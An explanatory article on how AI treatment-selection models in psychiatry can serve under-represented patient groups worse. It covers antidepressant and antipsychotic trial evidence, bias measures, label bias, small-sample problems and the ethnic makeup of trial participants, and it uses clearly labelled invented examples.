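# Bias across patient groups in AI-personalised psychiatric treatment

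## How treatment is personalised in psychiatry and what bias means here

Personalised psychiatry, often called precision psychiatry, means choosing treatment for a mental illness based on the patient's individual characteristics as well as the diagnosis. Researchers fit an algorithm to the histories of earlier patients, then use it to estimate how a new patient would fare on a given antidepressant, antipsychotic or other therapy. Most of those histories come from clinical trials and medical records that under-represent ethnic minorities, culturally distinct populations, people in poor countries and, in some trials, women. These groups make up a smaller share of the training data than of the patients on whom doctors use the algorithm. Whether this under-representation creates risks of bias that ordinary prescribing does not have depends on the doctor as much as on the algorithm.

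### Trial and error

A doctor treating depression can choose from many drugs but has little to indicate which will work for a particular patient. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* reports that doctors currently choose the first treatment by its average effect in everyone with the diagnosis. The patient takes the drug for some weeks, and if it fails, the doctor changes it or adds another.

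The largest study of this process is STAR*D, an American trial that enrolled 4,041 depressed adults at 41 clinics. Everyone started on citalopram, and those who did not recover could try up to three more treatments, each lasting about 12 weeks. Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, reanalysed the patient data according to the original protocol. They found that 25.5% reached remission, meaning near-absence of symptoms, on the first drug, and 35.0% after up to four treatments. The trial's own summary had put the cumulative figure at 67%, assuming that people who dropped out would have recovered as often as those who stayed. The trial's investigators dispute the lower figure, partly because the reanalysis leaves out more than 900 patients. Even if the higher figure is right, a third of patients would still be ill after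 as much as a year of treatment.

Average remission rates give little help in matching patients to drugs. In *Restoring STAR\*D* (2025), Xu, Kim and colleagues compared two drugs that doctors added to citalopram at the second treatment step. Of the 216 patients given bupropion, 25.0% remitted, as did 25.8% of the 225 given buspirone. Perhaps the same quarter of patients would have remitted on either drug, leaving nothing to personalise. Or perhaps one quarter needed bupropion and a different quarter needed buspirone, and perfect matching would have doubled the remission rate. The trial cannot show which is true, because each patient took only one of the two drugs.

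### From questionnaire to ranked list

A treatment-selection model predicts a patient's outcome under each of several treatments and recommends one. Perlman, Mehltretter and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression*, built one from 17 drug-company trials with 5,032 patients and six antidepressants. It uses age, sex, race and about two dozen symptom ratings, such as guilt, insomnia, loss of appetite and suicidal thoughts, to predict the probability of remission on each drug. The Taiwanese model in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* instead uses insurance claims, including the patient's other illnesses and past antidepressants, and lists drug regimens by their predicted probability of failure. PETRUSHKA, a tool from the University of Oxford (2026), also takes into account which side effects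 the patient most wants to avoid.

Ama is an invented patient, a 34-year-old Black woman with a new episode of depression. She fills in a questionnaire about sleep, appetite, mood, anxiety and concentration, and her doctor adds her age, sex, ethnicity and employment. Software converts the answers to the scales used in the training data. The model then runs once for each drug, with only the drug changed, and sorts the results. The first row of the table shows the list her doctor would see, and the other rows show what the model would have returned if one of her answers had been different. All the figures are invented.

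| Predicted chance of remission | Escitalopram | Venlafaxine | Bupropion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama (anxious, in work) | 46% | 41% | 35% |
| Ama, if she were out of work | 36% | 31% | 25% |
| Ama, if she were not anxious | 44% | 42% | 48% |

She and her doctor would probably start with escitalopram, unless its side effects worried her more than five percentage points were worth.

### Predicting recovery and predicting benefit

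If Ama lost her job, her chances would fall by ten points on every drug, but the drugs would stay in the same order. Employment is a prognostic factor in this example, meaning a characteristic that predicts the outcome whichever treatment the patient gets. Anxiety is an effect modifier, meaning a characteristic that changes how much better one treatment is than another. If Ama didn't have anxiety, bupropion would move from last place to first.

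Let p(d, x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x remits on drug d. The model recommends the drug with the highest p(d, x), so the choice between drugs A and B depends only on the sign of p(A, x) − p(B, x). A purely prognostic factor adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out. An effect modifier changes the difference, but it changes the recommendation only if it reverses the sign.

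Many tools that researchers describe as personalised mainly predict recovery. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, a Dutch team used routine data on 6,452 patients to flag those likely to do badly in treatment. A clinic can use such a warning to follow some patients more closely, but not to decide what to prescribe them.

The two tasks are easy to confuse because trials record whether patients improved, but not whether the drug caused the improvement. Van Dellen (2024), in *Precision psychiatry*, gives the example of psychosis, where about 51% of patients show at least a minimal response to antipsychotics and about 30% respond to placebo. So of every 51 recorded responders, about 30 would probably have improved anyway. A perfect test that identified only the 21 whom the drug itself helped would therefore have a sensitivity of 41% when scored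 against the trial's records, well below the 80% minimum for a usable biomarker in an American Psychiatric Association consensus statement. A model trained on the same records can score better than this perfect test by picking out people who would have improved without the drug.

It is still unclear how much effect modification exists. *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* (Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle, 2023) pooled 232 antidepressant trials with 57,313 participants. At every point in the range from worst to best response, people on the drug did better than people on placebo, by 3% to 14%. This could reflect a modest benefit for many patients or larger benefits for a few, because the method compares the spread of outcomes in two groups and cannot follow one person under both conditions. Meyerson and colleagues also caution that the result depends heavily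 on statistical assumptions. In Perlman and colleagues' data, some drugs did better than others for the population as a whole, much as they do in large meta-analyses. The order did change from patient to patient, and the model's usefulness depends on those changes being real.

### Measures of performance

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perlman and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.7 on patients held out from training, so given one patient who remitted and one who did not, it assigns a higher probability of remission to the one who remitted about 70% of the time.

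Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model correctly rules out). The same model had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 76%, so its balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Plain accuracy can make a poor model look good. If only one patient in ten remits, a model that predicts that nobody will remit is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

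A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted 40% chance of remission, about 40 should remit. If only 25 do, the model overestimates remission, however well it ranks the patients. The psychosis-risk model in *Development and validation of a machine learning model to identify individuals* ranked young people well, with an AUC of 0.827, but its calibration was suboptimal at the real frequency of the illness, one case to 526 other young people.

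External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a study or service that supplied none of its training data. The Dutch team tested each of three organisations' models on patients from the other two, and the AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.80. A model whose AUC fell from 0.80 on its own organisation's patients to 0.60 on patients from elsewhere would be overfitted to patterns specific to that organisation. Van Dellen criticises researchers in the field for mostly skipping external validation.

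A treatment-selection model can do well on all of these measures and still rank the drugs wrongly. Each patient in the data took one drug at a time, so researchers can check only the prediction for that drug. A model that uses only prognostic factors might reach an AUC of 0.7 and still not help clinicians choose between escitalopram and bupropion.

### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" has at least three meanings in the literature on fairness in psychiatric AI, and a model can be biased in any one sense without being biased in the others.

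Unequal accuracy means that the model's predictions are worse for one group, say an AUC of 0.72 in White patients and 0.60 in Black patients. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* attributes this to skewed training data, badly chosen proxy measures, and use on a population unlike the one in the training data. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. The paper's best-known example is the COMPAS algorithm in criminal justice, which was twice as likely to falsely flag Black defendants as future reoffenders as it was White defendants.

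Unequal benefit means that one group ends up with worse treatment when doctors follow the model's recommendations. Unequal accuracy often leads to unequal benefit, but not always. Suppose all three of Ama's probabilities were ten points too high because the model's training data included few Black women. Her forecast would be wrong, but escitalopram would still be the right first choice. If instead only escitalopram's probability were too high, by six points, the model's overall accuracy for Black women might look fine, but Ama would miss the better drug, venlafaxine.

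Copied inequality arises when a model reproduces unequal care from the past. If developers train a model to predict what psychiatrists prescribe, and psychiatrists have prescribed a good drug less often to one group, the most accurate model will also predict that drug less often for that group. Checking its predictions against the records won't reveal the problem, because the records contain the same inequality. *Psychiatry in the age of AI* raises this concern about diagnosis, warning that an algorithm trained on biased clinical records may reinforce the prejudice in them.

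### Unaided care as the yardstick

Fusar-Poli, Manchia and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Ethical considerations for precision psychiatry* that clinical prediction models carry "unprecedented ethical challenges". For bias, researchers can test this claim by comparing care that uses a model with what clinicians already do. A risk is new if a group does worse, relative to other patients, when doctors use the model than when similar doctors treat similar patients without it. A model that only matches clinicians' existing bias is still unfair, but it doesn't introduce a new risk. Van Dellen gives a likely example: both prediction models and clinicians tend to forecast less favourable outcomes for patients with less education.

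The comparison needs both the gap between groups and the remission rate in each group. Suppose 40% of majority patients and 30% of minority patients remit under ordinary care. If a tool raises these rates to 50% and 33%, the gap grows from 10 points to 17, although minority patients are better off than before. If the rates become 45% and 27%, the gap is similar, at 18 points, but the tool has harmed minority patients. The tool creates new inequality in both cases, but only the second would be a reason to withdraw it from minority patients. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases if a study reports only the gap.

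In several areas, ordinary care is a low standard to compare AI against. The most studied is the diagnosis of schizophrenia in the United States. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 55 studies and found that the odds of the diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black as for White people. If 10% of White patients in a clinic had the diagnosis, that ratio would correspond to about 21% of Black patients. If clinicians' prejudice were the whole cause, structured interviews, in which every patient answers the same questions, should shrink the gap. The odds ratio was 1.77 in studies that used structured interviews and 2.43 in those that used unstructured assessment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

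A later meta-analysis by van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, found a similar ratio, 2.07. It also found slightly more psychotic symptoms and experiences among Black people in surveys and other samples that do not depend on a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Van der Ven and colleagues conclude that diagnostic bias alone does not explain the disparity and that structural racism may contribute to the illness itself. The studies varied widely and most had a substantial risk of bias, so it is still unclear how much of the excess is misdiagnosis. Any such misdiagnosis enters an algorithm's training data as label bias, an error in the recorded diagnosis that differs between groups.

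With depression, the problem is the opposite: too little recognition and treatment. *Using the Electronic Medical Record to Examine Racial and Ethnic Differences* covers 85,790 American primary care patients in 2007. Doctors had diagnosed depression in 11.4% of White patients and 7.6% of African Americans. Among those with the diagnosis, 63% of White patients and 54% of African Americans had an antidepressant on their medication list. Together, these differences mean that about 7 in 100 White patients and 4 in 100 African Americans had both a diagnosis and a listed antidepressant. The records cannot show how many people in each group had undiagnosed depression or how many declined medication.

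Clozapine is the clearest case of unequal access to a particular drug. It is the only licensed medicine for schizophrenia that has not responded to other antipsychotics, as Ventura, Hayes and Fonseca de Freitas (2022) note in *Ethnic disparities in clozapine prescription for service-users with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*. Fonseca de Freitas, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Ethnic inequalities in clozapine use among people with treatment-resistant schizophrenia*, followed 2,239 such patients through the records of a south London mental health trust. They found that 87% of White British patients received clozapine, compared with 75% of Black African patients. After adjustment for factors including age, other diagnoses, drug use and previous detention, the odds of receiving clozapine were 0.49 times as high for Black African patients as for White British patients. South Asian patients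 did not differ significantly from White British patients.

Fonseca de Freitas and colleagues found that patients with a history of compulsory admission were much less likely to receive clozapine. About two thirds of the Black African patients had such a history, compared with 38% of the White British patients. A common medical explanation for ethnic differences in clozapine prescribing is that the drug can lower the white blood cell count, and a harmlessly low count is more common in people of African descent, which might put doctors off. The study did find low counts in 15% of Black African and 2% of White British patients, but a low count was not significantly related to whether a patient received the drug.

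The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because the study had no data on patients who refused clozapine or on physical illnesses that might rule it out. Being prescribed clozapine was also one way to qualify for the cohort, while patients who had never had the drug generally qualified only after trying six different antipsychotics. The study therefore probably missed many people who should have been offered clozapine but were not, and their ethnic breakdown is unknown.

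## Why a model can fail people unlike those it was trained on

A model trained on records of unequal care can repeat the inequality, but it can also fail a group of patients even when every record is accurate. In that case, the causes are who the training patients were, what the developers measured and how many patients they had.

### Patients who differ from the training data

Suppose 50% of anxious patients reach remission on drug A and 40% on drug B, while among patients without anxiety the rates are 35% on A and 45% on B. In a trial where 80% of participants are anxious, A has the higher overall remission rate, 47% to 41%. In a clinic where only 20% are anxious, B would have the higher rate, 44% to 38%. A doctor who prescribes by the trial's average will give most of the clinic's patients the worse drug. A model that uses anxiety as a predictor and has learned all four rates would pick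 the better drug for each group. Personalisation can therefore reduce the problem of a different patient mix, but it can't remove it, because models simplify. If nearly all the training patients were between 25 and 55, the model's forecast for a 75-year-old rests on a guess that the same pattern continues at that age.

A change in what the predictors mean is harder to deal with. Poor sleep might be linked to severe depression in the training population and to night shifts in another. A model that learned the first link will predict outcomes that are too poor for the night workers. If it lowers its forecast equally for every drug, the ranking of the drugs stays the same, as it did when Ama lost her job. But if poor sleepers in the training data also did relatively better on a sedating drug, the model will recommend that drug to people who sleep badly because of their working hours.

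Some effect modifiers are missing from the data. Suppose A works badly in people whose livers clear it quickly, and nobody measured clearance. The model's forecast for A then averages over the fast and slow clearers in the training population, so it will be too high for a group with many fast clearers. Adding ethnicity as a predictor would capture part of the difference, but it would also move the slow clearers in that group to B, even though A suits them.

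Statisticians have worked out when a trial result is transportable, meaning that it holds in another population. Let d(x) be A's remission rate minus B's among patients with characteristics x. A's average advantage in a clinic is the sum of d(x) over all kinds of patient, each weighted by its share of the clinic. A randomised trial can supply the values of d(x) under two main conditions:

- The characteristics in x include every effect modifier whose frequency differs between the trial and the clinic, so that patients with the same x would gain the same amount in either place.
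- Every kind of patient in the clinic also took part in the trial.

The treatment also has to be delivered the same way. A drug given with weekly visits in a trial may work better than the same drug given with no follow-up.

Researchers can count how many patients of each kind a trial included, but the groups quickly become too small as characteristics are combined. In a trial of two drugs with 400 people, a minority that makes up 10% has 40 patients. If a fifth of them are over 60 and a quarter of those are out of work, two people are left, one on each drug. Developers then have to assume that these patients respond like others who resemble them in some respects. Counting also can't reveal an unrecorded characteristic that changes how patients respond to treatment. Reweighting the trial data to match the clinic's patients doesn't solve this, because it corrects only for measured characteristics.

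### Two drugs and a small group

Even when the developers record the right characteristic, they may have too few patients to learn how it affects treatment response. In this invented example, most patients respond better to one of two drugs, but a minority group that makes up 10% of patients responds better to the other.

| Remission rate | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90% of patients) | 50% | 40% |
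| Minority (10% of patients) | 30% | 45% |
| Everyone | 48% | 40.5% |

A model with no data on group membership, or on anything related to it, can learn only the bottom row. It therefore recommends A to everyone, and the minority's remission rate is 15 points lower than it would be with B. Giving the minority B would raise the overall rate from 48% to just 49.5%, so a developer who looks only at that rate might not think the change worth making.

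Adding group membership to the model helps only partly. Suppose the trial gave each drug to 180 majority and 20 minority patients. For the minority, the standard error of the difference between the drugs (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.30 × 0.70/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 15 points. The true difference is also 15 points, so A will wrongly look better than B about one time in six. For the majority, the standard error is about 5 points and the true difference is 10, so the trial picks the wrong drug about 3% of the time. Reducing the minority's risk to 3% would take about 75 minority patients per drug. If they still made up 10% of participants, the trial would need 1,500 people instead of 400.

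Developers often make estimates for small groups less noisy by pulling them towards the overall pattern. This works well if the group resembles everyone else. Here A leads by 10 points in the majority and trails by 15 in the minority. Pulling the minority's estimate more than 60% of the way towards the majority's would therefore put A first for both groups, even if the trial had measured the minority's difference exactly.

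Collecting more data on the scarce group is the obvious remedy, but it uses money that could be spent on other things. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* describes a hypothetical team with a fixed budget that wants to predict depression and finds data on men more expensive than data on women. Collecting equal numbers of each would mean a smaller dataset. A larger dataset made up mostly of women might give higher accuracy overall, but the improvement would be for women. The team has to choose between the highest average accuracy and nearly equal accuracy for men and women, and it cannot use a statistical rule to decide.

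### Errors in the records and proxies

Label bias can affect recorded outcomes as well as diagnoses, and it is most damaging when the model is trained to predict the biased record itself. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* cites evidence that general practitioners fail to diagnose depression correctly in about half of cases. If they miss it more often in men, a model trained on their diagnoses will predict that men are less likely to be depressed than women with the same symptoms.

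A treatment-selection model is partly protected from errors in recorded remissions, because it needs only the difference between drugs. Suppose the records capture a share s of true remissions and wrongly list a share f of the patients who are still ill as remitted. The recorded difference between two drugs is then (s − f) times the true difference, so the better drug still ranks first as long as s is larger than f. But the recorded difference is smaller, which makes it harder to detect. If the minority's records in the two-drug example captured 80% of remissions and wrongly listed 10% of the patients who were still ill as remitted, B's lead would shrink from 15 points to 10.5. With 20 minority patients per drug, the trial would then pick the wrong drug about one time in four.

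This protection disappears if the error depends on the drug. If people in one group tend to report drowsiness on a questionnaire item about low energy, a sedating antidepressant will look worse for them than it is. Misdiagnosis can have a similar effect. If doctors record some Black patients' bipolar disorder as schizophrenia, those patients' responses to antipsychotics enter the schizophrenia data, and a model may learn a racial difference in response that is really a difference in illness.

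Leaving race out of a model doesn't stop race from influencing its recommendations, because other characteristics can act as proxies that carry information about race. In the south London clozapine cohort, for example, a history of compulsory admission was much more common among Black African patients than among White British patients. A model trained to predict who receives clozapine could reproduce part of the ethnic gap from admission history alone.

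Poverty has many proxies, including employment, postcode and missed appointments. In insurance claims, a patient who stops collecting a drug because of the cost can look the same as one whom the drug didn't help. If A costs more than B, a model may learn that A works badly in poor patients and steer them to B, when they needed help paying for A. Removing every proxy isn't safe either, because in the two-drug example the model would need a proxy for group membership to give minority patients the better drug.

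### Whether the choice of antidepressant matters

All of this harm depends on different drugs helping different patients. If every antidepressant gave every patient nearly the same benefit, a wrong recommendation would do little harm in any group. Several research teams have looked for differences in benefit between patients by comparing the spread of outcomes on drug and on placebo. The variability ratio is the standard deviation of outcomes in patients given the drug divided by the standard deviation in those given placebo. A drug that adds the same benefit for everyone shifts the outcomes without spreading them out, so the ratio is 1.

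For antidepressants, the ratio is almost exactly 1. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) combined 169 trials with 58,687 patients and estimated the ratio at 1.00 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.02). The average benefit over placebo was about 2 points on the 17-item Hamilton scale, a standard depression rating. *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* (Maslej, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) found a ratio of 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) in 91 trials, after allowing for average scores at the end of treatment. These results do not independently confirm each other. An editorial published with the 2021 paper counted it as the fifth meta-analysis of the same source research, according to Physician's Weekly.

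Some teams reached a different conclusion because they used a different measure. One analysis of these trials divided each standard deviation by the group's average improvement and concluded that the effects of antidepressants do vary. That correction assumes that the spread grows in proportion to the average. Volkmann and colleagues found that the spread hardly grows at all in these trials, so the correction makes outcomes on the drug look less variable than they are.

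The variability ratio can also be 1 when a drug's effect differs greatly between patients. Suppose half of patients would improve by 4 points on placebo and the other half by 12. A drug that adds 2 points for everyone gives improvements of 6 and 14. A drug that adds 10 points for the first half and subtracts 6 for the second gives improvements of 14 and 6. Both drugs have an average benefit of 2 points and a variability ratio of 1, but only the first half of patients should get the second drug.

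The two drugs differ in the correlation, ρ, between a patient's improvement on placebo and the extra effect of the drug. If v is the variability ratio and SDp is the standard deviation on placebo, the standard deviation of the drug's effect is SDp × (√(v² − 1 + ρ²) − ρ). Volkmann and colleagues set v to 1.02, the top of their interval, and SDp to 7.66 points. The last column assumes the effects follow a bell curve around the average of 2 points.

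| Correlation (ρ) | Largest standard deviation of the drug's effect | Patients who gain more than 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 points | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5 points | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 points | 8.9% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 points | 22.1% |
| −0.6 | 9.4 points | 29.8% |

The dispute is largely about ρ. Volkmann and colleagues think a strong negative correlation is unlikely and prefer the simpler explanation, that the effect is nearly constant. McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, argue that we should expect a negative value, because the drug can add little for a patient who already gets much better on placebo.

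McCutcheon and colleagues estimated the correlation for antipsychotics in three ways. In one trial, 88 patients took placebo first and many then switched to an antipsychotic, and the correlation between their changes in the two periods was −0.62. A regression on age, sex and initial severity in the same trial gave −0.32. A comparison across 66 trials with 17,202 patients gave −0.39. Even with the weakest estimate, −0.32, the effects of antipsychotics varied widely. The average benefit was 8.6 points on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard rating of schizophrenia symptoms, but a quarter of patients gained at least 17.7 points and another quarter did at least half a point worse than they would have on placebo.

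These correlations are probably too strong. In the trial where patients switched, the score on the day of the switch is both the end of the placebo period and the start of the drug period. If a patient happens to score too low that day, the placebo looks better and the drug looks worse, so measurement error creates a negative correlation. The comparison across trials has the same weakness, because each trial's placebo result enters both sides of the correlation. The patients had also just come off their previous medication, so their change on placebo includes withdrawal effects, as McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge. The argument about room for improvement is still good, and it makes a correlation of zero or above hard to defend as the default.

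Nobody has settled the correlation for antidepressants. If it were −0.32 and the variability ratio were exactly 1, the standard deviation of the effect would be about 5 points. If the effects also followed a bell curve, about 15% of patients would gain more than 7 points, and about a third would do worse than on placebo. A third seems high for drugs that doctors have used for decades, which is a reason to expect a weaker correlation or a less symmetrical spread of effects.

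The dispute over ρ matters less for a small group, though. Suppose an antidepressant improves symptoms by 2.5 points in 90% of patients and worsens them by 2.5 points in the other 10%, and ρ is zero. The average benefit is 2 points and the variability ratio is about 1.02, which is within the interval that Volkmann and colleagues found. A drug could therefore harm a minority group, on average, without the method detecting it. The ratio also can't reflect people who weren't in the trials. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) points out that trials may narrow the range of responses by excluding patients with treatment resistance, other illnesses or severe symptoms, and that a total score may hide variation in particular symptoms.

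Howes and Chapman also propose calling a ratio of 1.2 small. That would be misleading for antidepressants because, with no correlation, a ratio of 1.2 would mean a standard deviation of about 5 points, more than twice the average benefit.

Most of this evidence compares drugs with placebo, whereas a treatment-selection model compares drugs with one another. If no antidepressant's effect varied between patients, the difference between any two couldn't vary either, and the model would have nothing to learn. Even if effects do vary, the same patients might benefit from every drug, and choosing between drugs would still gain nothing. There are few direct comparisons. Maslej and colleagues found outcomes 11% more variable on noradrenergic antidepressants than on selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, the most widely used class, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once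 they allowed for the length of treatment. *Heterogeneity and efficacy of antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia* compared clozapine with other antipsychotics and found a variability ratio of 0.98 (0.90 to 1.06) in patients without strictly defined treatment resistance. In patients with it, the ratio was 1.84, but this came from four studies, and the interval of 0.85 to 4.02 is consistent with anything from slightly less variation to much more.

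With data on individual patients, researchers can search more directly for groups in which a treatment's effect differs. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) explains causal forests, which look for such groups by repeatedly dividing patients by their characteristics. A causal forest can find a characteristic that changes the treatment's effect even when the variability ratio is 1, but only if the data include that characteristic and enough patients have it.

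The objection is therefore partly right. The antidepressant trials give no evidence that the wrong drug typically lowers a group's remission rate by anything like the 15 points in the invented example. But the same evidence also reduces the benefit anyone can expect from a treatment-selection model, so it is a poor reason to accept the risk of using one. The evidence also covers only symptoms. Two antidepressants can relieve depression equally well but have very different side effects, so the wrong choice can harm a patient even if their symptoms improve just as much.

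### What an algorithm could add to clinicians' bias

Clinicians also learn from too few patients of some kinds and rely on biased records. An algorithm could make this worse by repeating one error at every site, shaping the data that developers later use to retrain it, or leading clinicians to trust it too much. Only the last has experimental evidence from antidepressant prescribing.

Suppose 100 clinics each learned from their own 20 minority patients per drug. About 17 of them would choose the wrong drug. If all 100 instead used a model trained on one such sample, there would be a one-in-six chance that every clinic chose wrongly. The expected harm is the same, but nobody could notice the error by seeing that minority patients do better at another clinic, because every clinic would choose the same drug. But one update would correct all 100 clinics at once. Clinicians' errors probably aren't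 independent either, since any misdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black Americans is unlikely to be confined to a few clinics. This risk follows from arithmetic, and how much it adds in practice would depend on how many services used the same model.

Retraining a model on the results of its own recommendations could make such an error permanent. If doctors follow the model in the two-drug example and give A to everyone, the clinic stops collecting data on how minority patients do on B. The new records show a 30% remission rate among minority patients and no sign that another drug would have done better, so the model's mistake looks like a poor prognosis. In ordinary care, some minority patients would get B because doctors' prescribing habits differ, although comparing them fairly with those on A would be difficult. There seems to be no documented case of this feedback loop in psychiatric prescribing,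 perhaps because few models have been in routine use long enough for developers to retrain them this way.

Clinicians might also defer to a recommendation because it seems to be about this particular patient. But *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* explains that a patient's predicted probability is the frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and the patient may differ from them in ways that matter. The paper suggests that software could show on screen that the patient belongs to a group in which so many out of 100 people have the condition. For a patient from an under-represented population, it would also help to show how many people in that group came from the same population.

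Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested deference directly by giving 220 clinicians written descriptions of patients with depression, some with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. They compared the clinicians' choices with those of expert psychopharmacologists. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians did worse than they had without a recommendation. If a model is wrong more often for one group, that group would bear more of this harm. The experiment used written cases and did not test whether calling a recommendation personal makes clinicians more likely to follow it.

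## Who takes part in the trials that supply the data

How well a model can serve a small group depends partly on how many people from that group were in the training data, and in psychiatry that number is often impossible to determine. The largest survey, *Reporting and representation of race and ethnicity in 1683 RCTs of pharmacotherapy* (Bellato, Raduà and colleagues, 2025), covers randomised drug trials with 375,120 participants. Only 39% of the trials reported race or ethnicity, and the last three columns of the table describe only that 39%.

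| Diagnosis (adults) | Trials | Participants | Trials reporting race or ethnicity | White, including Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 226 | 66,560 | 53% | 84% | 5% | 2% |
| Schizophrenia | 221 | 64,405 | 38% | 68% | 20% | 4% |
| Bipolar disorder | 181 | 39,690 | 44% | 72% | 11% | 6% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 67 | 24,336 | 57% | 89% | 6% | 1% |
| Obsessive compulsive disorder | 132 | 9,627 | 14% | 90% | 1% | 2% |

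About 59% of American trials reported participants' race, compared with 12% of those in Asia and the Middle East, so the percentages lean towards American participants and almost certainly understate the share who were Asian. Across all diagnoses, 2.7% of participants with a recorded race were Asian, yet trials run entirely in Asia and the Middle East enrolled 6% of everyone in the survey. Researchers in Japan may not ask about race because nearly all their patients are Japanese, and some countries restrict collecting such data.

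The share of psychotherapy trials for depression that reported participants' race or ethnicity rose from 16% to 55% between 1981 and 2016, according to a review by Polo and colleagues cited in *Race, Ethnicity, and Other Cultural Background Factors in Trials* (De Jesús-Romero, Holder-Dixon and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a review of 379 trials funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and published between 1995 and 2004. Of those, 91.6% reported participants' sex, but only 47.8% gave full information on race or ethnicity, and another 25.6% gave incomplete information. In the paper's own review of 62 trials of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, only 17 reported race, and 15 of those were American. De Jesús-Romero and colleagues warn that a trial can include minority patients without reporting them.

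### Under-represented compared with whom

*Decades After the NIH Revitalization Act* (2026) compares participants in 166 American antidepressant trials, run between 1993 and 2025, with the populations of the states where they recruited. Only 39% of the trials reported race and 33% reported ethnicity. In those that did, Hispanic people made up 12.4% of participants and 17.2% of the population. The corresponding figures were 4.1% and 5.7% for Asian Americans, and 0.4% and 0.9% for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Black people made up 20.2% of participants and 13.5% of the population, according to a summary in The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry, but that difference was not statistically significant.

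Bellato and colleagues found a similar change across psychiatric drug trials in the United States, where Black adults were under-represented until the early 2010s and have been over-represented since. Developers often rely on older trials, so a model's training data may be less diverse than recent trials would suggest.

The people who take a drug are sometimes a better comparison for trial participants than the general population. Women were 58% of participants in the antidepressant trials and 51% of the population, but *Decades After the NIH Revitalization Act* also reports that they are 67% of Americans who take antidepressants. For a model that helps doctors choose antidepressants, women are therefore under-represented, even though they were most of the participants.

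Comparing trial participants with the people currently taking a drug can hide underrepresentation when access to treatment is unequal. If doctors miss depression more often in African Americans, fewer African Americans will be taking antidepressants, and a trial with few Black participants will look representative. A better benchmark would be everyone with the illness, but estimating the makeup of that group requires population surveys that don't rely on doctors' diagnoses.

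### Language requirements in British trials

British depression trials have been much less diverse than American ones. *Language-related eligibility criteria in UK randomised trials* (Isaacs, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed full reports published between 2010 and early 2022 by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder. In the median depression trial, 97% of participants were White, compared with about 82% of people in England and Wales at the 2021 census. The most diverse of the 23 depression trials was half White, but it had only 16 participants. The review probably missed some trials because of a fault in the funder's search system. Most of the 23 tested talking therapies or ways of organising care, and only five mainly tested drugs or electroconvulsive therapy, so the 97% figure is indirect evidence about the data used to build antidepressant models.

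Thirteen of the depression trials explicitly required some ability in English. They had a higher median share of participants who were not White than the other ten trials (5.7% compared with 2.8%), although a language requirement might be expected to lower it. Perhaps researchers tend to state such a requirement when they expect to meet patients who speak little English. Four of the other ten trials had criteria about completing questionnaires or giving consent, which recruiters could also use to turn away people with limited English.

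Few trials offered language help. Only one depression report mentioned working with a translator, and that may have been only for an earlier feasibility study. In a trial of counselling for postnatal depression, researchers turned away eight women for poor English. Two others had some language assistance, but the researchers later wrote that they should have excluded these women too. The trial of electroconvulsive therapy required a minimum verbal IQ and estimated each person's by asking them to read aloud irregularly spelled English words. A fluent Bengali speaker with little English could fail that test regardless of intelligence.

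Patients need little English to take a tablet, but they usually need more to help researchers measure whether it worked. In 22 of the 23 depression trials, the main outcome came from patients' own answers to questionnaires or interviews. The nine diabetes trials in the same review all used clinical or behavioural measures, such as blood sugar or daily steps. Isaacs and colleagues point out that translating a talking therapy might turn it into a different treatment, whereas language help in a drug trial is unlikely to change what is being tested. The lack of interpreters is therefore harder to justify in drug trials.

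More diverse recruitment is possible. One of the diabetes trials aimed for a quarter of its participants to be South Asian, and 305 of 1,366 were. *When psychiatry does not learn* cites research at a London mental health trust in which participants' ethnicity broadly matched that of the eligible patients.

### Where the trials took place

Among the drug trials in Bellato and colleagues' survey, those run only in the United States enrolled 36% of participants, those in Europe 17% and those in Oceania 10%. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, supplied 0.3%, or roughly 1,100 participants in 12 trials. Central and South America supplied another 0.3%.

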